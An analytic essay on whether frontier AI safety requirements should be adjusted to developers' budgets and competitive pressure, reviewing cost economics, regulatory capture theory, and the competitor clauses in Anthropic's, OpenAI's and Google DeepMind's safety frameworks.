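# Should AI safety requirements be adjusted to developers' budgets and competitive position? The case for flexibility and the risk of regulatory capture

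## Safety requirements that rise with capability, and what it means to adjust them

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, a growing number of them have promised to strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on those promises. These promises and rules are capability-linked requirements, which means that a developer must apply specific safeguards once its model has a specific dangerous ability.

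Safeguards cost money, and some developers have much more of it than others. Developers also compete, so a company that stops to improve its safeguards may fall behind a less careful rival. Some people therefore want requirements adjusted to a developer's budget or its rivals' conduct. Others object that a small budget doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous, and that the firms with the most at stake will end up writing the exceptions.

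### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a good example of such a requirement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection. AI systems reach this threshold if they could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. As mitigations, or protective measures, Anthropic lists filters against misuse, exemptions from the filters for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

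Anthropic first used this package in May 2025, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The filters would not stop a thief who copied the weights and ran the model elsewhere, so the company also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit makes copying them slow and gives the company time to notice.

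Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give this kind of help. But its policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model fell well short of the threshold, which it had not yet done. The burden of proof is therefore as much a part of the requirement as the description of the ability, and a developer could relax the requirement by shifting that burden without changing the wording about weapons.

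*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for protecting model weights, each matched to a class of attackers grouped by their resources. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is enough for most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, SL3 for criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 for most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams, not as a compliance regime, but they have become a convenient way to describe how much security a model needs. Anthropic, for example, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to design a new biological weapon.

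### Who has published such policies, and which laws refer to them

A safety framework is a company's published policy stating its capability thresholds and the mitigations it will apply at each. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more joined later. METR, a research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax were among the signatories that had not published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

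METR found mitigations for released models in all twelve documents, protection of the weights in eleven, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies also measure the same danger differently. OpenAI compares the help that a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The difference matters because a baseline fixed in 2021 does not change when rivals release new models, whereas "uniquely" seems to allow a reading in which a model stops counting as dangerous once another company's model can do the same thing.

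The frameworks have since become more complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also said the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

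Those deadlines come from laws that grew partly out of the company policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to those policies. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. In both cases the company sets the thresholds itself, so much of the room for adjustment lies inside the company, before any regulator sees the result.

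### Fixed costs, running costs and small firms

Some compliance costs hardly vary with how many people use a model. A developer has to test for biological-weapons ability before release whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The cost of most security engineering also depends little on the number of customers. RAND's benchmark for SL3, for example, includes dedicated devices for handling the weights, a programme against insider threats, continuing penetration tests, and mock attacks by a well-funded, elite outside team.

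Monitoring is different because its cost rises with every query. Anthropic reports that its classifiers add a "moderate compute overhead", meaning processing beyond what the model needs to produce an answer.

If safety has a fixed yearly cost *F* and monitoring costs *v* per unit of use, the total cost for *q* units is *F + vq*, or *F/q + v* per unit. As use grows, *F/q* shrinks towards zero while *v* stays the same. In an invented example, *F* is $30 million and monitoring adds 5% to the computing bill. A firm that spends $100 million a year on computing then pays $35 million for safety, or 35% of that bill. A firm that spends $10 billion pays $530 million, or 5.3%. Monitoring is 5% of the bill for both firms, so the difference in percentage comes from *F*.

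Older kinds of regulation have had the same effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's view that proving a new drug safe and effective costs large, established companies relatively less than small innovators, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. His point holds even for rules that do more good than harm.

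The two kinds of cost are less distinct than the algebra suggests. A firm has to build a classifier before using it to filter anything, and a large firm has more employees to vet and more copies of its weights to track. Small firms can also rent some of their security. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern cloud providers, but this applies to SL1. The SL4 benchmark calls for specialised hardware on every external interface, which is probably much harder to rent. RAND also cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so even the smaller firms among the first to reach a given ability are not poor, though firms that reach it later by cheaper methods may be.

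A firm's means do not change how dangerous its model is. The threshold for biological weapons describes a model, and a thief who steals that model from a company of fifty people has the same thing as a thief who steals it from a company of fifty thousand. But people use "proportionality" to refer to both the danger and the firm's means. RAND writes of security measures "proportionate to the risk presented by a model", while advocates of relief for small firms usually mean a burden in proportion to the firm's means. A rule can easily be proportionate in one sense and not in the other. Anthropic recommends "an effort to spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden". It is hard to disagree with that, but the difficulty lies in deciding which burdens are unnecessary.

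Developers already adjust safety measures to their resources to some extent, without any rule permitting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a common procedure in which a company tests whether a model crosses a threshold, then applies mitigations and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It acknowledges that developers' choice of mitigations varies with "organizational resources" and the level of remaining risk they aim for, among other things.

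### Four things that can change

A call for "flexible" requirements means little until it is clear which part of the requirement is supposed to move.

One thing lawmakers can adjust is which developers a rule covers. They usually set either a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or a size threshold, based on revenue, assets or headcount. A firm below the threshold faces fewer requirements or none, even if its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The exemption does not reduce safety if no small firm ever trains such a model, but that assumption becomes less likely to hold as training gets cheaper.

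A regulator can instead apply the rule to every developer but require less of some. A developer short of money might have to use the same misuse filters as its larger competitors but secure its model weights only to SL2 rather than SL3. It would save money by omitting the defenses against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees that SL3 adds to SL2.

The duty may also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a version of a competitor clause, which lets a company change its mitigations in response to other developers' actions. These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world in which a rival already sells an equally dangerous model. Absolute risk is the total risk that the model poses. If a careless competitor already offers the same help to would-be poisoners, one more unfiltered model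 may add little risk. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and total risk then rises even though each believes it has added little.

The last of the four changes is to how and when developers prove that they meet the requirements. A regulator might accept one safety analysis for a whole family of models, as Anthropic suggests, or allow small firms to submit shorter forms or file later. This is the only one of the four changes that can leave the required level of safety intact, because the filters and locks can stay the same while the paperwork gets lighter. An extra year to file a report is harmless if the filters are already running, but safety suffers if the developer also gets an extra year to install them. Flexibility about what counts as proof can also weaken safety. Anthropic now recommends that the industry be required to make a strong argument that a model is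 safe, instead of following a fixed list of measures, and it concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A lenient enough judge of these arguments could therefore lower the standard without any change to the rule.

### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

The main objection to any adjustment is that the firms that benefit from it will also have shaped it. This is usually called regulatory capture. The idea owes most to *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although the phrase doesn't appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

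Stigler asked why an industry with enough political power to win favours from the state so often asks for regulation when it could presumably ask for cash. He answered that a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains among existing firms. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.

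Stigler's most careful evidence concerned weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Across the states, he found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where the average railway haul was long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were good. Good roads are a public-spirited reason to permit heavy trucks, but the other two patterns look more like the influence of farmers and railways.

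Another of Stigler's examples shows regulation favoring small firms, which are usually seen as its victims. Under the federal quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. Relief for small AI developers may correct for fixed costs, or it may be what their political influence got them.

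Four decades later, Carpenter and Moss (2014) offered a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say capture occurs when the firms in an industry, through their own "intent and action", repeatedly steer the rules that govern them, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and towards their own. They distinguish two forms. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms avoid the cost of regulation by getting rules weakened or feebly enforced. Carpenter and Moss think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive, and suggest this is because lighter regulation can benefit a whole industry at once, while a barrier helps some firms at the expense of others.

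Commentators on AI have mostly worried that safety rules will create barriers for smaller firms. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that leading AI developers face fierce competition and may therefore benefit from supporting onerous safety rules, whose costs fall hardest on smaller firms. In this "Bootlegger and Baptist" pattern, named after the illegal distillers and the preachers who both favoured bans on selling liquor, sincere safety advocates make the moral case and incumbents profit, without any need to conspire. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a different account of the history, although it opposes a central AI regulator. It argues that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers.

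R Street's argument establishes a motive, and for Carpenter and Moss a motive is not enough. Nor is the fact that a firm gains. A claim of capture, on their standard, needs three things:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, that is, one stated clearly enough for evidence or argument to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

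This standard of proof directly contradicts Stigler, who held that a regulation's true purpose should be deduced from its effects. Almost any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a US workplace rule on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped pressing for changes once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but the rule could also have survived because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American rule, or public support. Carpenter and Moss find the evidence of intent and action incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they regard as the nearest thing to a proven case.

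They admit that such a high bar may miss some real cases. It still seems right here, because fixed costs mean that almost any serious safety requirement will favour large developers, and almost any exemption will favour somebody. If benefit were proof of capture, strict and lenient rules would both count as captured. Even a finding of capture would not settle what to do. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule worse but still better than nothing. If a company lobbied for an exemption, that may be a reason to repeal the exemption but keep the rule.

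A company that loosens its own voluntary safety framework has not captured a regulator, since no regulator was involved. But once a statute such as SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, changing the framework also changes the company's legal obligations, which brings the situation closer to regulatory capture.

Each case therefore raises the same four questions. The first is whether the change affected the requirement's coverage, the level of safety, the dependence on rivals, or what proof is required and when. The second is who decided. Carpenter and Moss consider loosening by an elected legislature less likely to amount to capture than the same loosening by an agency, and a company that amends its own promise is neither accountable to voters nor bound by statute. The third is what happened to the risk, as distinct from the cost. The fourth is who gained, and what evidence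 there is that they worked to bring the change about.

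## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The policy has always made some allowance for what rivals do. At first this was an exception for emergencies. In the current version, Anthropic promises some of the strongest safeguards only if its rivals are careful too, or if it is far ahead of them.

### From emergencies to ordinary competition

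METR developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that METR suggested an escape clause from the start. The clause would let a developer continue despite the danger if it believed that other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

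The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much narrower exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed the policy for GovAI, report that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would itself help with defence. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The exception no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe, so it could apply when an ordinary competitor took less care.

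Every commitment in the old policy was therefore conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out, but many readers had a different impression. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anyone who took that sentence at face value would expect Anthropic to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

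Version 2.2 also made one standard easier to meet, without any reference to rivals. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against weapons misuse, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting round the filters. Karnofsky later gave another reason: he thinks it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Both reasons may be true, but only the first is about how dangerous the model was.

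### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to take alone.

Anthropic still promises to maintain the filters and security controls that it introduced in May 2025. SL4 security, which the old policy reserved for more capable models under the name ASL-4, is now an industry-wide recommendation. Version 3.0 also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry make a strong argument that risks are contained. The old policy required a similar argument at a lower threshold, when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold.

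GovAI notes that nothing already in place became weaker. Anthropic gave up promises about models it had not yet built, including the implied promise to pause. In exchange, it began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals, and Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. In the reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the dangers.

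Williams and Freund also point to a change in Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, the old and new rules would often lead to the same result. But when it doesn't know, the default stays in place, and that default is now the weaker safeguards. This matters because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

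### The three scenarios in the current text

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. An appendix on competitors sets out three scenarios. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely.

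In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is the closest remaining commitment to the old promise to pause, but it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also may not apply often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

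The condition "Competitors have strong safety measures" requires strong evidence about the measures of every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will. If all of them can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can. Anthropic is not bound by this promise if even one of them is careless about safety.

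That leaves out the situation most people worry about, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to delay in that situation. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover.

The "general upleveling" clause applies at any level of capability. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it will not necessarily delay a model for this. The test compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, not with Anthropic's budget. If a rival's data centre design made some protection cheap, Anthropic could decline to copy it because its own version would cost several times more, even if it could easily afford that. The clause protects the company's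 competitive position regardless of its finances.

In a footnote, Anthropic asks that smaller developers be spared needless burden. This request concerns only who should have to submit a safety analysis under a system of outside oversight that Anthropic recommends but that does not yet exist. Still, if a firm does not have to argue that its model is safe, nobody may find out that the filters are missing.

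### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 is a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do and the result may be bad for all of them. The overall risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic loosened its promises in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

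Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because under the old policy crossing one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The record from that period fits his account. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic abolished a threshold just as its models were approaching it, which could suggest a less flattering motive, but the timing is weak evidence because Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025.

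Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) instead described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on evidence like this would look alarmist, encourage its competitors and persuade nobody.

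Both Anthropic and Karnofsky quote RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible". This argument is weaker than it looks, because version 3.0 moved SL4, one level lower, into the recommendations. Karnofsky also makes a broader claim. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

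The burden he describes is mostly lost time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, counts $131 billion in hand. With that much money, Anthropic couldn't easily claim that it can't afford safety requirements, and it doesn't. It argues from its competitive position, which gives almost no support to adjusting requirements to a developer's budget.

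Karnofsky also argues more generally for getting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", because staff who find a measure unreasonable will comply on paper and ignore its purpose, and because excessive demands turn people against safety work in general. He contrasts two of Anthropic's goals. The requirement to make models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, was difficult but achievable, and he believes it led many departments to cooperate on something they would otherwise have neglected. The requirement to keep out state-backed attackers was so far from achievable that the only options seemed to be desperate long shots or ordinary incremental work. This is decent evidence that achievable targets motivate a company better, but it doesn't show that those targets are safe enough.

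### When "I will if you will" works

A small example shows what a conditional promise can and cannot do. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back until safeguards are ready. In each pair of invented numbers, the first is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B, counting both profit and the risk of catastrophe.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
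| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both hold back, but A will hold back only if it is confident enough that B will too. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. At *p* = 0.5, A races, and if B has the same doubts about A, both get 2 instead of 4. Here "I will if you will" produces safety as long as each can check on the other, because checking brings *p* close to 1.

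The more rivals A has, the harder it is for A to be confident that all of them will hold back. Suppose A has four rivals, each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, and a single careless one does as much damage as B does in the table. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just short of what A needs. Anthropic's demand for strong evidence about all competitors also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows.

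If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market, then racing is worth 3*p* + 2 to A, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Being able to check is no longer enough, because if A sees B holding back, A does better by breaking its promise. The promise could still work if something, such as a law, forced A to keep it. B would then know that A would match its choice, and would be choosing between outcomes worth 4 and 2. Appendix A has no such force behind it, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

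Karnofsky strongly doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes AI development, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so this reason doesn't rule one out. His view makes more sense if some of these companies would rather race than have everyone hold back. A developer in second place might prefer this if a joint pause kept the leader ahead, and then no promise by the leader would change its mind.

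Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and he describes Appendix A as a signal of intentions. This view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official explanation, which relies on a collective action argument. If he is right about the rivals, conditional promises will do little to restrain them, and only an outside rule can.

### Objections and replies

GovAI's Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that people would not react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk but defended the release. Other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new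 reports.

They also argued that the remedy for a collective action problem is regulation, and that Anthropic had done less to obtain it than its own reasoning required. (Amodei has since proposed federal legislation.) They added that collective action did not explain why Anthropic made so few promises that would do little harm to its competitive position, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

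Others objected to the broken promise itself. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. The commenter had long argued that Anthropic could not achieve the security it was promising. Karnofsky replies that people should judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. That seems fair for a promise nobody could have kept. But the table shows a cost he doesn't dwell on. A conditional promise works by making others more confident, and a company that has already withdrawn one set of commitments will find that harder to do.

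Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, questions the premise that a careful developer has to stay at the front. Amodei's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's example leads other companies to adopt responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees, for example, to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate". By Amodei's own account, a company can also set an example from second place. If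 so, Anthropic would lose less influence from a pause than its collective action argument suggests.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more favourable view. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer was publishing in a structured way, and the promise to match rivals' better safeguards.

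Their comparison is persuasive about honesty, but the temptation they describe remains. Version 3.4 still allows Anthropic to justify a model partly by the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The question of whether such reasoning leaves total risk unchanged applies more directly to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses.

### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Anthropic's staff assess the company's own models and, as far as they can, those of its rivals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own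 officials and governing bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions, although the Trust can request a review at any time. These rules do not directly change the company's duties under laws such as SB 53, which it handles in a separate compliance document.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on such judgements. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold's definition to exclude cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived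 from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded that this model did not. The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky, who had predicted that honesty would be easier once a finding no longer triggered a pause. However, a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things. The declaration matters for Appendix A because the scenario in which Anthropic leads covers models that the company "will imminently develop". In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating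 the implications".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

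A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Karnofsky had not believed that a policy like this one would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. The delay counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion but not clearly against Karnofsky's prediction, because Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards the legislation he wants, not as something Appendix A required. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

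The delay also weakens the claim that a leading developer cannot slow down unless its competitors do, at least when the slowdown lasts only six weeks. The terms for ending it are less reassuring. The old policy tied the end of a pause to a standard of protection, although Anthropic never clearly defined that standard for the higher levels. This time, Amodei has said that the company could extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, as Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

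## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on rivals' weaker safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reserve the right to weaken a safeguard if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model with less protection. The idea is that an attacker turned away by one company will go to the rival, so the stricter company pays for a safeguard that stops almost nobody. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause until February 2026.

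This argument is about marginal risk, which is reasonable to measure. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can reliably estimate a model's absolute risk, but a company can often find out whether its model helps an attacker more than existing tools do. European transport regulators use a related principle, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But a careless competitor sets a lower bar than the state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) says it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. According to this GovAI brief, at least six of thirteen frameworks refer to competitors' models, although it is unclear how much weight Microsoft and Amazon give those models.

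### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. The framework is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

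The first version, from 2023, had no clause about rivals. The second, dated 15 April 2025, has one that applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the situation has arisen;
- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
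- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to validate this.

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can go, but the limit depends on the rival. If the rival has no misuse filter, almost any filter would be more protective. The framework's clause covers a rival that releases a dangerous system or merely develops one, though OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only release. A terrorist can't use an unreleased model without stealing it, so the argument from marginal risk is much weaker when the rival hasn't released its system.

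OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations to leadership. One factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The clause's conditions don't apply to this routine judgement. If a careless rival has raised the baseline risk, the group could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient from the start, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a careful reader might still notice the rival's influence.

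Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. It may not last in its present form, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has apparently not published a replacement yet.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, has no such clause. (It cites the EU rule on similarly safe models only to decide when a report needs updating.) In it, OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it states no exception for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor, it would still have to meet that standard, although it largely decides for itself what is acceptable.

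### Google DeepMind's and Meta's tests

Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, did not compare its models with competitors'. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. The new version still allowed lower security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

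That provision remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind also considers rivals' models in its routine decisions on whether to release a model that people could misuse. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

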